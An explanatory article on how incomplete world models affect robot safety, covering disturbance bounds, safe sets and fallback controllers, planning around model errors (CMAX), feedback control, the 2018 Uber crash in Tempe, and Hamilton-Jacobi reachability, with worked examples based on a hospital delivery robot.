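# When it matters that a robot's model of the world is incomplete, and how modular design keeps safety guarantees

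## What is in a robot's world model, and how can it be incomplete?

To decide how to move based on what it senses, a robot needs a world model, which is whatever it uses to represent its surroundings and predict the effects of its actions. The model may be two equations for the wheels, a map of a building or a neural network trained on camera images. Every model leaves things out. For example, a map of a hospital corridor shows walls and doors but not the colour of the paint, which doesn't matter to a delivery robot. The map may also omit a wet patch by the sink, which could matter a great deal to the robot.

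Model error is the difference between what the model predicts and what happens. Engineers have worked for decades to keep machines safe despite this error. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) credit Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s, with connecting such games to safety. Isaacs asked whether an evader can escape a pursuer who plays perfectly. Safety engineers treat the robot's controller as the evader and the model error as the pursuer. If the controller can avoid failure even when the error is as harmful as possible, they have a safety guarantee, which is a proof that the robot stays out of stated failure states as long as stated assumptions hold.

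### Where a model enters

In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that any system that interacts with the world, such as a robot, needs a model of the relevant parts of it, citing Conant and Ashby (1970). Where that model is found varies between systems. For a simple control system, engineers write differential equations during design and derive control laws from them. The finished machine contains the laws, which reflect the equations only indirectly. A self-driving car, by contrast, builds most of its model while it drives.

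A delivery robot carrying medicines along a hospital corridor takes measurements with a laser scanner and a camera (sensing). Its software uses these to estimate where the robot is, how fast it is moving and what is around it (state estimation), computes where everything will be a moment later under various commands (prediction), and picks a route and a speed (planning). A controller then converts that choice into motor currents many times a second. Every step uses a model. The scanner's software depends on an assumed relation between the returning light and distance, state estimation on the assumption that people do not vanish between two scans, and prediction and planning on an assumed law of motion. The engineer who tuned the controller assumed a certain mass and grip.

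Hsu and colleagues write the law of motion as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k)).

Here x is the state, the list of quantities that suffices to predict what happens next, u is the command, and k counts time steps. The disturbance d stands for everything f leaves out or gets wrong, such as wind, motor wear and errors in the equations. A second equation of the same form gives the sensor readings. Because the robot receives only these readings, it keeps an estimate of the state, either as a probability distribution over possible states or as a set of all the states it might be in.

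That estimate can fail even when the sensors work. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) describes how an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona on 18 March 2018. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software then relabelled her several times, as a vehicle, "other" and a bicycle, and each time it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It never established a trajectory for her.

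A learned world model uses neural networks in place of the equations in a classical model. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) describes the usual parts: an encoder that compresses camera images into a latent (a compressed internal representation), a dynamics network that predicts a distribution over the next latent for each action, and a decoder that reconstructs an image from a latent. The numbers in a latent have no ready physical meaning, so an engineer can't simply write in a limit such as "wind below 5 m/s", as they could with a classical model. An arbitrary change to those numbers may not correspond to anything that could physically happen.

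### The corridor robot's stopping distance

Some arithmetic will help from here on. The delivery robot travels at 2 m/s. When an obstacle appears it takes 0.3 s to react, rolling on at full speed, and then brakes at 2 m/s². It stops in

reaction time × speed + speed² / (2 × braking) = 0.3 × 2 + 2² / (2 × 2) = 1.6 m.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a theorem prover to verify a more general condition for stationary obstacles. The distance to the obstacle must exceed

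v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv),

where v is the speed, b the braking, ε the longest reaction delay and A the acceleration that the robot may apply until it reacts. With A = 0 this is the formula above. With A = 1 m/s² the corridor robot needs about 1.97 m, because it is still speeding up during the 0.3 s before the brakes engage.

### Five kinds of incompleteness

The simplest gap is an imprecise parameter, where the model includes the right quantity but its value is uncertain. For example, the corridor robot's tyres grip less on a dusty floor, and its operator knows only that its braking deceleration is between 1.2 and 2 m/s². A guarantee then has to hold for every value in that range, including the lowest.

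An unmodelled effect is an influence that the equations leave out even though it acts on quantities they contain. For example, a cyclist might estimate journey time from distance and usual speed but forget the headwind. An engineer makes the same mistake by using the 1.6 m formula for a robot that may still be accelerating, and the result is off by 37 cm. Mitsch and colleagues correct a similar omission in the dynamic window algorithm, a well-known obstacle avoidance method. The algorithm treats the robot's speed as something the software can set instantly, but a real robot takes time to change speed.

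A model is more fundamentally incomplete when it has no way to represent a possibility. Many robots keep an occupancy grid, a map that divides the floor into squares and stores the probability that something stands on each one. An open stairwell appears on this grid as a row of empty squares. Measuring occupancy more accurately does not help, because the grid has no way to record that a square has no floor.

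Sometimes the model can represent a fact, but the sensors do not supply it. Seo and Bajcsy give the example of a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same motion may land the egg properly or flip it over, depending on the egg's mass and the amount of oil on the spatula, neither of which the camera shows. Sensors also miss a vehicle hidden behind a truck. Jha and colleagues propose adding a low-probability "ghost" object there, so that the planner avoids any action that would be dangerous if the vehicle existed. This works only if the model has a category for the hidden object. A grid that cannot represent holes, for example, has no way to include a possible stairwell.

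Jha and colleagues also describe a worse version, in which the fact is visible but the software that interprets the images drops it. They imagine a car whose perception software cannot detect red cars. Its model contains no red cars and predicts none, and the next reading matches that prediction, so the model appears accurate until the car hits one.

The last gap is in the definition of harm, so better knowledge of the robot's brakes would not expose it. Mitsch and colleagues analyse passive safety, which requires that the robot never collide with anything while it is moving. A robot can satisfy this property by stopping in front of a moving hospital bed, even if the porters pushing it cannot stop in time. They therefore also verify a stricter property, passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to leave the other party enough room to stop. By the same calculation as before, porters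 who walk at 1.5 m/s, take 1 s to react and slow the bed at 0.75 m/s² need 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 m.

More data narrows some of these gaps, but Jaime Fisac, one of the three reviewers above, said in Princeton Engineering's *To guarantee safety, these robots dance the bolero* (2022) that a gap between model and world will exist no matter how careful the design or how large the training set. The usual response is to allow a wider range of disturbances d. Hsu and colleagues point out that some set of disturbances will always make the model fit any recorded history. In their extreme case, the model f(x, u, d) = d, the next state can be anything, so no observation can contradict the model, but it is useless for planning.

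Enlarging d can cover imprecise parameters, unmodelled effects and hidden facts, but it makes the robot less useful. It does not help with the stairwell. If the model cannot express the state "has fallen", no disturbance leads there, and the robot passes its safety check at the top of the stairs. Enlarging d does not correct a faulty definition of harm either, since the check covers only the failures on its list.

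### The form of a safety guarantee

That list is the failure set. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on AI assistance for racing drivers, defines it with a margin function g(x) that falls below zero exactly in the states that count as failure, for instance when the car is off the track. For the corridor robot, g could be the distance to the nearest obstacle less a centimetre. Worst-case guarantees then share one form, whatever the method behind them:

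from every allowed starting state, for every sequence of disturbances d(0), d(1), d(2), … within the assumed set D, and at every time step k, the state x(k) lies outside the failure set.

The set D is the disturbance bound, an assumed limit on how far reality may depart from the model. In the corridor, the bound might be that braking deceleration is at least 1.2 m/s² and reaction time is at most 0.3 s. If someone spills cooking oil and braking drops to 0.5 m/s², the theorem is still true but no longer applies to that corridor.

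According to Hsu and colleagues, a safety guarantee establishes the conditions under which a system will not suffer a specified class of failures. They reply to critics who sometimes object that such guarantees aim at absolute safety, which nobody can deliver, that this is a misreading. Engineers call the conditions in a guarantee the operational design domain, for example "on a motorway, in daylight". *Safety with Agency* likens the domain to a social contract between the robot's operator, the public and policymakers about when the robot must be safe.

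The proof itself cannot establish that the conditions hold. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that their own method covers all possible executions of the model, even if there are infinitely many, but cannot show whether the model is realistic. In *Models, Perception, Validation*, Rushby (2022) distinguishes two kinds of model. Designers have a prescriptive model, which specifies how the machine should behave, and verification shows that the machine as built matches it. Concluding that the machine is safe also requires a descriptive model of the world in which it will run.

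Under a weaker, probabilistic safety guarantee, the robot avoids failure with probability at least 1 − δ, so some failures are permitted even when every assumption holds. Hsu and colleagues consider this acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner if failures are rare enough, but troubling for cars, because the most dangerous events are often improbable and a statistical assessment can miss them.

To prove that a robot will avoid failure at every future time step, without checking each step, it is enough to find a safe set. This is a region of states that contains no failure and that some controller can keep the robot inside forever, whatever disturbance D allows. A state outside the failure set is not necessarily in a safe set, because failure may already be unavoidable from there. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) identifies the fundamental problem of safety-critical control as the possibility that an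 action which violates no constraint now will lead to such a state. For example, a corridor robot that is 1 m from a wall and moving straight at it at 2 m/s has not hit anything yet, but it needs 1.6 m to stop.

The largest possible safe set is called the viability kernel. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it as the boundary between states from which some control input can keep the system safe for all time and states from which none can. It is hard to compute because, for general nonlinear motion, the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the limit of the standard numerical method at about six variables.

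Engineers therefore often settle for a simple fallback controller that they verify in advance, and work with its recoverable set, the states from which that controller can still avoid every failure. If the corridor robot's fallback is to brake in a straight line, then at 2 m/s on a clean floor, with nothing else moving, its recoverable set is every position with more than 1.6 m clear ahead. A robot that could also swerve might avoid failure from closer in, so this fallback rules out some actions that are in fact safe. This loss is called conservatism. Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may return a robot that never moves, the extreme case of conservatism, even though it is perfectly safe in an empty corridor.

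The fallback controller is a verified component, meaning that someone has proved it behaves as specified under stated assumptions. A component is unverified if nobody has proved anything about its behaviour. Learned planners and image classifiers are usually unverified, however well they perform in tests. Designs such as the Simplex architecture let an unverified controller drive as long as the fallback could still take over.

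### How good is the model, and how safe are the actions?

The computer scientist John Rushby and his colleagues at SRI International split the safety of an autonomous system into a perception question (how good is the model of the world?) and an action question (how safe are the chosen actions, given the model?). In their 2020 paper, Jha and colleagues argue that the action question is the tractable one. Even if a neural network proposes the plan, conventional software can check it against the model, and engineers know how to verify conventional software. In the corridor, the software checks only whether the model shows more than 1.6 m clear ahead.

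The model may be wrong about whether 1.6 m is clear or whether the brakes deliver 2 m/s². Jha and colleagues require only that the model be "safely approximate", which means that any action that is safe according to the model is also safe in the world. The model may still rule out some actions that are safe. A robot that mistakes an empty cardboard box for a concrete block takes an unnecessary detour, which this condition allows, but one that mistakes a concrete block for a box could hit it. Their paper is, as they say, purely conceptual, without mathematics or a case study, so it supports the division as a way to organise a safety argument but offers no evidence that anyone can build such a model. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard checks actions by simulating them against the model, so it inherits the model's mistakes. They add that, from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering,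 nobody can assure the accuracy of a model built by machine learning.

Four of the five gaps fall under the question about the model. The fifth, an incomplete statement of harm, falls under neither question, because a robot with an accurate model and a correct check can still park in front of the hospital bed.

Designers also have to decide which collisions the proof should exclude. In *Toward the Design of Robotic Software with Verifiable Safety*, Cheng, Rickert and colleagues (2009) noted that a person can deliberately strike a robot that has done all it can to get out of the way, and that a verification tool will count this as a failure. They proposed dividing responsibility in advance. Their sample rule for a robot arm states that no object will come within 2 cm of the arm's tip unless the sensor has detected it beforehand, within 1 ms. If an object breaks this rule and hits the arm,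 the surroundings are at fault. The robot is responsible for all other collisions, and verification covers only those. They tried some of these ideas on a small wheeled robot, using a verified controller to keep it from driving off the edge of a slope as it climbed, in surroundings where nothing else moved.

Mitsch and colleagues later detailed what each safety property assumes about obstacles. Static safety assumes that obstacles never move. Passive safety assumes only that their top speed is known, and passive friendly safety also assumes a minimum braking ability and a maximum reaction time. These assumptions make a proof possible, but they also determine who bears the remaining risk. Suppose the proof for the corridor robot assumes that nobody steps out of a doorway less than 1.6 m ahead of it. If a child steps out 1 m ahead, the robot hits the child even though the proof is still valid.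 The hospital therefore has to check whether the assumption holds in its corridors before it relies on the proof.

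## When does an error in the model make no difference?

A robot can often finish its job with a model that is wrong. It may avoid the places where the model is wrong, correct the error using feedback from its sensors, or rely on each prediction so briefly that the error stays small. In each case, a theorem guarantees, under certain conditions, that the robot will reach its goal or perform well on average. But a robot can do both and still occasionally hit someone, so a model that is good enough for the job may still be unsafe.

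### Planning around the error

Suppose the corridor robot's map omits the wet patch by the sink. If the robot can pass on the other side, it only needs to detect that its predictions fail at the patch, not learn how slippery the patch is. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into an algorithm called CMAX. The usual remedy is to correct the model and plan again, but that requires knowing which part is wrong. Many planning models also come from long computations that a robot cannot redo while it is moving. CMAX changes only the costs that the planner assigns to actions, not the model's predictions.

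The algorithm assumes that each action, taken in a given state, always leads to the same next state and costs between 0 and 1. The robot then repeats four steps:

1. Plan: search ahead through the model from the current state, within a fixed computing budget, and pick the path with the lowest total of cost so far and estimated cost to the goal.
2. Act: carry out only the first action on that path.
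3. Compare: check whether the robot ended up where the model predicted. If it did not, add this pair of state and action to a list of incorrect pairs.
4. Penalise: from now on, charge every listed pair a cost equal to the total number of states. No path that visits each state once can cost more than that, so the planner tries every other route first.

If the corridor robot commands a move of one square forward on the wet patch and slides two, it lists that move as incorrect and plans a route past the patch, without ever learning anything about friction.

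Vemula and colleagues prove that a robot using CMAX reaches its goal in at most N² steps, where N is the number of states. If the robot can search all N states before each action, the limit falls to N(E + 1), where E is the number of incorrect state-action pairs. This is because the robot changes its plan only when it discovers a new error, which can happen at most E times, and between discoveries it follows a path of at most N steps. For example, a corridor 30 m long and 2 m wide, divided into half-metre squares, has 240 states. With three incorrect pairs, the limit is 240 × 4 = 960 steps, compared with 240² = 57,600 from the general formula.

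The proof requires that, at every moment, some path to the goal avoids all the pairs listed so far, though that path may still contain undiscovered errors. The robot's initial cost estimates must also never exceed the true costs. The proof also assumes, as is common in work on shortest paths, that the robot can reach the goal from every state. This rules out serious accidents, because a robot that has fallen down a stairwell can no longer reach the ward. CMAX discovers an error in the model by acting on it, so it suits errors that leave the robot able to carry on.

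One such error is a wrong weight. Vemula and colleagues had a PR2, a two-armed research robot, carry an object past an obstacle. With a light wooden block, the arm went over the top in 26 steps and 22.8 seconds. They then swapped the block for a heavy dumbbell but kept the light weight in the model. Partway up, the arm reached the torque limits of its joints. The robot penalised the upward moves that had failed and took the dumbbell behind the obstacle instead, in 36 steps and 25.8 seconds.

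In another test, the arm's shoulder lift joint was disabled but the model was left unchanged. With seven joints and ten positions for each, the arm has 10 million states, too many to learn about one by one. CMAX therefore penalises a whole region around each failure and ignores discrepancies small enough for the arm's low-level controller to correct. The arm reached its target with the other joints in 13 steps and 32.4 seconds, compared with 10 steps and 25.8 seconds when the shoulder worked. The size of the region needs tuning because a large region also penalises moves that the model predicts correctly, while a small one means the robot must find the errors almost one at a time.

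These physical runs are demonstrations, with one time for each condition, so the simulations are better evidence of how often the method works. In 20 simulated trials, a gripper had to push a block past obstacles that were missing from its model. CMAX succeeded in 16, and a planner that knew about the obstacles succeeded in 17. Two alternatives that tried to learn a correction to the model during the task succeeded in only 3 and 10, because they needed too many attempts to learn it.

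Avoiding the model's errors stops helping when the model is wrong almost everywhere. On a simulated grid with ice on 40% of the squares, CMAX needed 231 steps on average, compared with 1,220 for Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action by trial, without a model. With ice on 80% of the squares, CMAX needed 2,869 steps and Q-learning 996. Sometimes the robot has no way round the error. Vemula and colleagues give the example of a spring-loaded door that the robot's model represents as an ordinary one. The door never moves as predicted, so CMAX penalises every push.

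Repetition causes a similar problem, because a robot that does the same task every day keeps adding to its list of penalised moves. Vemula, Bagnell and Likhachev (2020), in *CMAX++*, simulated a robot driving 200 laps of a track with icy patches. With CMAX, the robot finished all the laps in only 2 of 10 trials, because it eventually penalised every move out of an icy patch and got stuck there. CMAX++ keeps a separate cost estimate for each move that the model predicts wrongly. This estimate adds the cost of making the move to the estimated cost of continuing from where the robot really ended up. The planner can then use the move if experience shows that it leads somewhere useful. With CMAX++, the robot finished in all 10 trials, though its early laps were slower. An adaptive version avoids the slow start by preferring CMAX's detours in early laps and relying more on learned costs later.

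Vemula and colleagues' CMAX++ no longer needs a path free of known errors. Its guarantees instead require an optimistic model, which never overestimates the cost of reaching the goal. A map that leaves out ice is optimistic, but one that shows an open door as locked may not be. With an optimistic model, the robot reaches the goal on every repetition, and its path cost eventually becomes the lowest possible. But a safety check needs a model that errs in the opposite direction, like Jha and colleagues' "safely approximate" one. A map without the ice would help CMAX++ find the quickest route, but it would also let a safety check approve driving onto the ice at full speed.

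Both algorithms have to make a mistake before they can avoid it. *Learning Model Preconditions for Planning with Multiple Models* (LaGrassa and Kroemer, 2022) instead trains a neural network to predict how far each model's forecast will be from the real outcome. A model's precondition is the set of states and actions for which this predicted error is below a chosen limit. The planner uses a model only within its precondition, and if several models qualify, it prefers the fastest. Training penalizes underestimates of the error more than overestimates, because an overestimate only rules out a usable action.

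The experiments used a robot arm that placed steel rods in a box or a partly closed drawer. The arm had a physics simulator, which was slow, and simple geometric models, which were fast but covered only some of the interactions. For the box, planning took 0.40 seconds on average with preconditions and 31.23 seconds with the simulator alone. Planning with the fast model alone took 0.19 seconds, but the plans often failed. The model treated the rod as rigidly fixed in the gripper, so it predicted success for grasps near the end of the rod, where a real rod pivots and drops. Many of the plans that the planner ranked best used those grasps.

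An error can matter even in places where the robot need not go, because a planner searches for the best path, and an error that makes a bad action look good will draw the robot towards it. The opposite error, which makes a good action look bad, only causes a detour. Preconditions reduce the first problem as long as the error predictor is right, but the predictor is learned and has not been proven correct.

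### Correcting the error by feedback

Some errors affect the robot everywhere it goes, so it can't avoid them by taking another route. For example, the corridor robot's steering may be slightly stronger than its model predicts. But the robot measures its position again a moment later and can correct any deviation from its path.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, calculated how much such an error costs. They studied the most straightforward use of an estimated model, which control engineers call certainty equivalence: fit the model to data, then design the controller as if the model were exactly right. The true system follows

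x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k),

where x is the state, u the command, w random noise, and A and B are matrices that the designer knows only approximately. The cost at each step is a weighted sum of the squares of the state and the command, and the goal is the lowest average cost over an unlimited time. If the estimates of A and B are each within ε of the truth, then

average cost with the estimated model − lowest possible average cost ≤ C ε²,

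where C depends on the system. Halving the model error thus cuts the guaranteed limit on the loss to a quarter. Because estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of data points, the loss shrinks in proportion to the number itself. Mania and colleagues prove a similar result for robots that see only part of the state through noisy sensors.

The loss is so small because the average cost is almost flat near its minimum, like the ground near the bottom of a smooth valley. A small model error shifts the controller only slightly away from the best setting, so the average cost barely rises.

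The corridor robot's steering makes a simple example. Let x be its distance from the centre line and u the sideways correction, and let the model be x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k). If the squares of x and u count equally, the best rule is u = −0.618x, so the robot corrects about 62% of its offset at each step. Now suppose that the real steering is b times as strong as in the model. The robot keeps the same rule, and its average cost compares with that of the best rule for the real steering as follows:

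| Real strength b | Extra average cost |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.15% |
| 1.2 | 0.61% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 364% |
| above 3.24 | grows without limit |

Raising the error from 10% to 20% multiplies the loss by four, as expected from the theorem. By b = 3, the loss is about six times the square rule's prediction. Above b = 3.24, each correction overshoots so far that the robot ends up further from the centre line than before, and it swings wider until it hits a wall.

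The theorem applies only while its bound on the loss is smaller than the variance of the noise, and the constants in that bound are very large. For the steering example, they limit the guarantee to errors below about 0.09%, even though the table shows little harm at 20%. In NeurIPS's review of *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019), the reviewers raised the concern that these constants are relatively large and difficult to interpret. The theorem therefore explains why small errors do little harm, but it is little help to an engineer deciding whether a particular error is small enough.

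An alternative is a robust controller, which is designed to allow for model error. Mania and colleagues compare their result with an earlier robust design by Dean and others, in which the loss grows in proportion to ε. With a very accurate model, certainty equivalence has a smaller loss. But it is guaranteed to keep the system stable only at a much smaller ε, and Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness is important when uncertainty is moderate. Experiments by Dean and others showed the same pattern.

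The result also assumes that the equations have the right form and only the numbers in A and B are wrong. If the robot is towing a loaded trolley, the trolley's angle is an extra state variable, which no choice of A and B for the robot alone can represent. Wheels that grip until they suddenly slide do not behave linearly. Feedback may still work in such cases, but this theorem does not cover them.

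### Relying on each prediction only briefly

The longer a robot relies on a prediction without checking it, the more a model error can grow. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns from rewards or penalties for its actions, a standard result called the simulation lemma gives an upper bound on this growth.

Suppose that at each step the model gives the wrong probabilities for what happens next, but only slightly: for any event, the model's probability differs from the true one by at most ε. Now run the same controller in the model and in the real world from the same starting state. One can match up the two runs so that at each step they separate with probability at most ε. After k steps, the chance that they have separated is at most kε. Until they separate, they have the same costs. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected costs at step k therefore differ by at most kε,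 and adding these up over H steps, from k = 0 to k = H − 1, gives

difference in expected total cost ≤ ε H(H − 1)/2.

If the robot uses the model to choose its controller, it may overrate the controller it chooses and underrate the best one. The chosen controller can then perform worse than the best one by up to twice the largest error in the robot's ratings.

Suppose the corridor robot's model ignores wheel slip, but the wheels slip with probability 0.001 in each tenth of a second. An emergency stop from 2 m/s takes 0.3 s to react and 1 s to brake, or 13 steps. The lemma limits the cost error to 0.001 × 13 × 12/2 = 0.078, out of a possible 13. Over a one-minute trip of 600 steps, the limit is about 180 out of a possible 600. The trip has about 46 times as many steps as the stop, but its limit is about 2,300 times as large. Over five minutes, the limit exceeds the highest possible cost, so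 the lemma gives no information about the error.

This is a worst case, and whether real errors accumulate this badly depends on how the system responds to them. Suppose an uneven floor pushes the robot 1 mm to the left at every step. Without steering corrections, it is 60 cm off course after one minute (600 steps). With the rule u = −0.618x, it settles 1.6 mm off course, because each correction removes most of the offset before the next push. The same push has a much larger effect in a system where offsets grow by themselves, such as a robot balancing on two wheels. If each offset grew by just 1% per step, the total offset after 600 steps would be 39 m, so the robot would have fallen over long before then. Mania and colleagues say that modelling errors can grow like this over long horizons, which is why most earlier work built in some allowance for them.

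A robot can keep the relevant horizon short by measuring its surroundings and replanning several times a second. For an emergency stop, the corridor robot's model only has to be right for the next 1.3 seconds. If its speedometer reads 2 m/s when the true speed is 2.02 m/s, this 1% error makes the stop less than 3 cm longer. If the robot tracked its position by speedometer alone, the same error would put its position estimate off by half a metre after 50 m of corridor. Frequent replanning limits how far the robot's predictions drift, but it does not make wheel slip less likely. The chance of at least one slip during the one-minute trip is still about 45%.

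### An average can hide a collision

The results on feedback and on horizons both limit an average cost. A safety requirement is a threshold, which the robot either crosses or does not. Suppose the corridor robot brakes at 2 m/s² in 99 of every 100 emergency stops, and at 1.2 m/s² in the other one because the floor is dusty. Its model assumes 2 m/s² every time and predicts a stopping distance of 1.6 m. On the dusty floor the true distance is

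0.3 × 2 + 2²/(2 × 1.2) = 2.27 m.

The average stopping distance is 1.607 m, so on average the model is wrong by less than a centimetre. But if the robot starts each stop 1.7 m from an obstacle, it hits the obstacle once in every hundred stops, at about 1.2 m/s. If it starts from 2.5 m away, the same model error never causes a collision. Safety depends on whether the largest error fits inside the margin, which the average does not show. Proofs of safety therefore usually start from a disturbance bound, an upper limit on the error.

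Optimisation tends to use up the safety margin. A planner that minimises travel time will brake as late as its model permits, which leaves the robot at the threshold where a tiny error in the wrong direction causes a collision. Feedback tolerates small model errors when the cost is nearly flat around the optimum, but the cost is not flat at this threshold. The quadratic cost in Mania and colleagues' theorem also has no penalty for hitting a wall. An offset of 40 cm has 16 times the cost of one of 10 cm, whether or not there is a wall 30 cm away.

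The simulation lemma has the same weakness for rare events. Over the 13 steps of an emergency stop, an error of 0.001 per step can change the probability of a collision by up to 0.013. If the model predicts one collision per million stops, the true rate could be up to about 13,000 per million without violating the lemma. An error that hardly affects the average cost can be far larger than the risk the designers want to measure.

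### The crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a model that worked on nearly every trip. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). None of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that Uber recorded in autonomous mode involved a car hitting a pedestrian, and the road had no recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years. An error that affected only people crossing outside a crosswalk would hardly have shown up in an average over those trips.

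The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and its label, which came with a typical goal. For instance, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It assigned no such goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict that one would cross the road only from measured movement, and only if it had consistently labelled the person as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers and that the software never labelled this woman, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, as a pedestrian.

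Objects labelled "other" also had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. The NTSB's timeline shows how this, and the loss of her earlier positions at each relabelling, affected the predictions:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
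| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors kept detecting her until the crash, and a line through the positions they gave the software would have pointed across the road. Frequent replanning did not help either, because the software restarted its prediction each time it changed her label, and treated her as moving along the road whenever a label persisted.

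The car was travelling at 43 mph when the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

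Police determined that the car could have braked at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². Based on the speeds in the NTSB's timeline, the car was roughly 22 m from the point of impact when the software recognised the danger. At 9 m/s², it would have needed about 21 m to stop if the brakes had acted instantly. With a 0.2-second delay, it would still have hit her, but at about 14 mph instead of 39. At 7 m/s², it would have needed about 27 m even with no delay. The limits on braking are therefore why the late prediction led to a collision at nearly full speed.

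The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other 3.

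The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, not the software. She had been looking at her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and its poor oversight of operators. Uber had relied on the operator to keep the software's errors from causing harm, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact.

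After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers* reports Uber's claim to the NTSB that the new version would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Starting that early, the car would not have needed to brake hard. At 3.9 seconds before impact it was about 74 m away, and steady braking at 2.7 m/s², well under half of Uber's limit, would have stopped it in time.

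## Can safety be guaranteed when a component is known only within bounds?

Safety can be guaranteed as long as the bounds are correct. The usual approach is worst-case design, which requires the robot to stay safe for every value the unknown quantity might take. The designer doesn't need to know the true value, but the robot must always behave as if conditions were as bad as the bounds allow.

The corridor robot's operator knows only that it brakes at between 1.2 and 2 m/s². Weaker braking always means a longer stop, so a robot that is safe at 1.2 m/s² is safe at every value in the range, even if the grip changes partway through the stop. From 2 m/s it then needs 2.27 m instead of 1.6 m. If its scanner sees only 1.6 m ahead, it has to slow down until

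0.3 × v + v² / (2 × 1.2) = 1.6,

which gives v ≈ 1.63 m/s. A 30 m corridor now takes 18.4 s instead of 15 s. The lost speed is the price of not knowing the floor, and the robot pays it on clean floors too.

Braking is an easy case because the same value is the worst everywhere. But a push to the left from an uneven floor is dangerous near the left wall and harmless near the right one, and the push may change direction while the robot is still correcting for the previous push. The designer has to allow for every possible sequence of pushes, and there are far too many to check one by one.

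### Control against disturbance as a game

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability covers all the disturbance sequences at once by treating the problem as a two-player game of the kind Isaacs studied. In the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), one player picks the robot's commands to prevent failure, and the other picks the disturbance to cause it.

At each instant, the disturbance player can respond to the robot's current command but cannot foresee later ones. Real wind does not react to steering, but Bansal and colleagues explain that one of the disturbances that could occur will happen to be the worst for the commands chosen, and the guarantee has to cover it.

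The solution of the game is a value function V(x), the smallest safety margin g that the robot will ever reach from state x if both players play perfectly. If V(x) is positive, the robot can avoid failure whatever the disturbance does. If V(x) is negative, the disturbance can force a failure, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Bansal and colleagues call these states the effective unsafe set.

For the corridor robot, let g be the distance to an obstacle that appears s metres ahead. The value at that moment is the distance left over after the worst possible stop:

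V = s − 0.3v − v² / 2.4.

With 1.6 m ahead and a speed of 2 m/s, V is −0.67, so the robot is 67 cm short. At 1.63 m/s, V is zero, and at 1 m/s the robot has 88 cm to spare.

Most systems have no such formula, so a computer works backwards over a grid of states. It starts by giving each state its present margin, g(x). For each state it then tries every command, finds the disturbance that leads to the lowest next value, and keeps the command for which this lowest value is highest:

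new V(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

The first pass finds the states from which the disturbance can force a failure in one step, the second pass finds those from which it can do so in two, and so on. The computer stops when the values no longer change. In continuous time, the same rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, a partial differential equation.

The value function also provides a fallback controller. While V is above zero, the robot can use any command. When V reaches zero, it must use the command that raises V most under the worst disturbance. This restricts the robot as little as possible for the given disturbance bound, because every state outside the effective unsafe set stays available.

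The difficulty is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points, and six need a trillion, or 8 terabytes for a single copy of the values. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a graphics processor, but on this grid, even a computer 100 times as fast can handle only one more variable in the same time.

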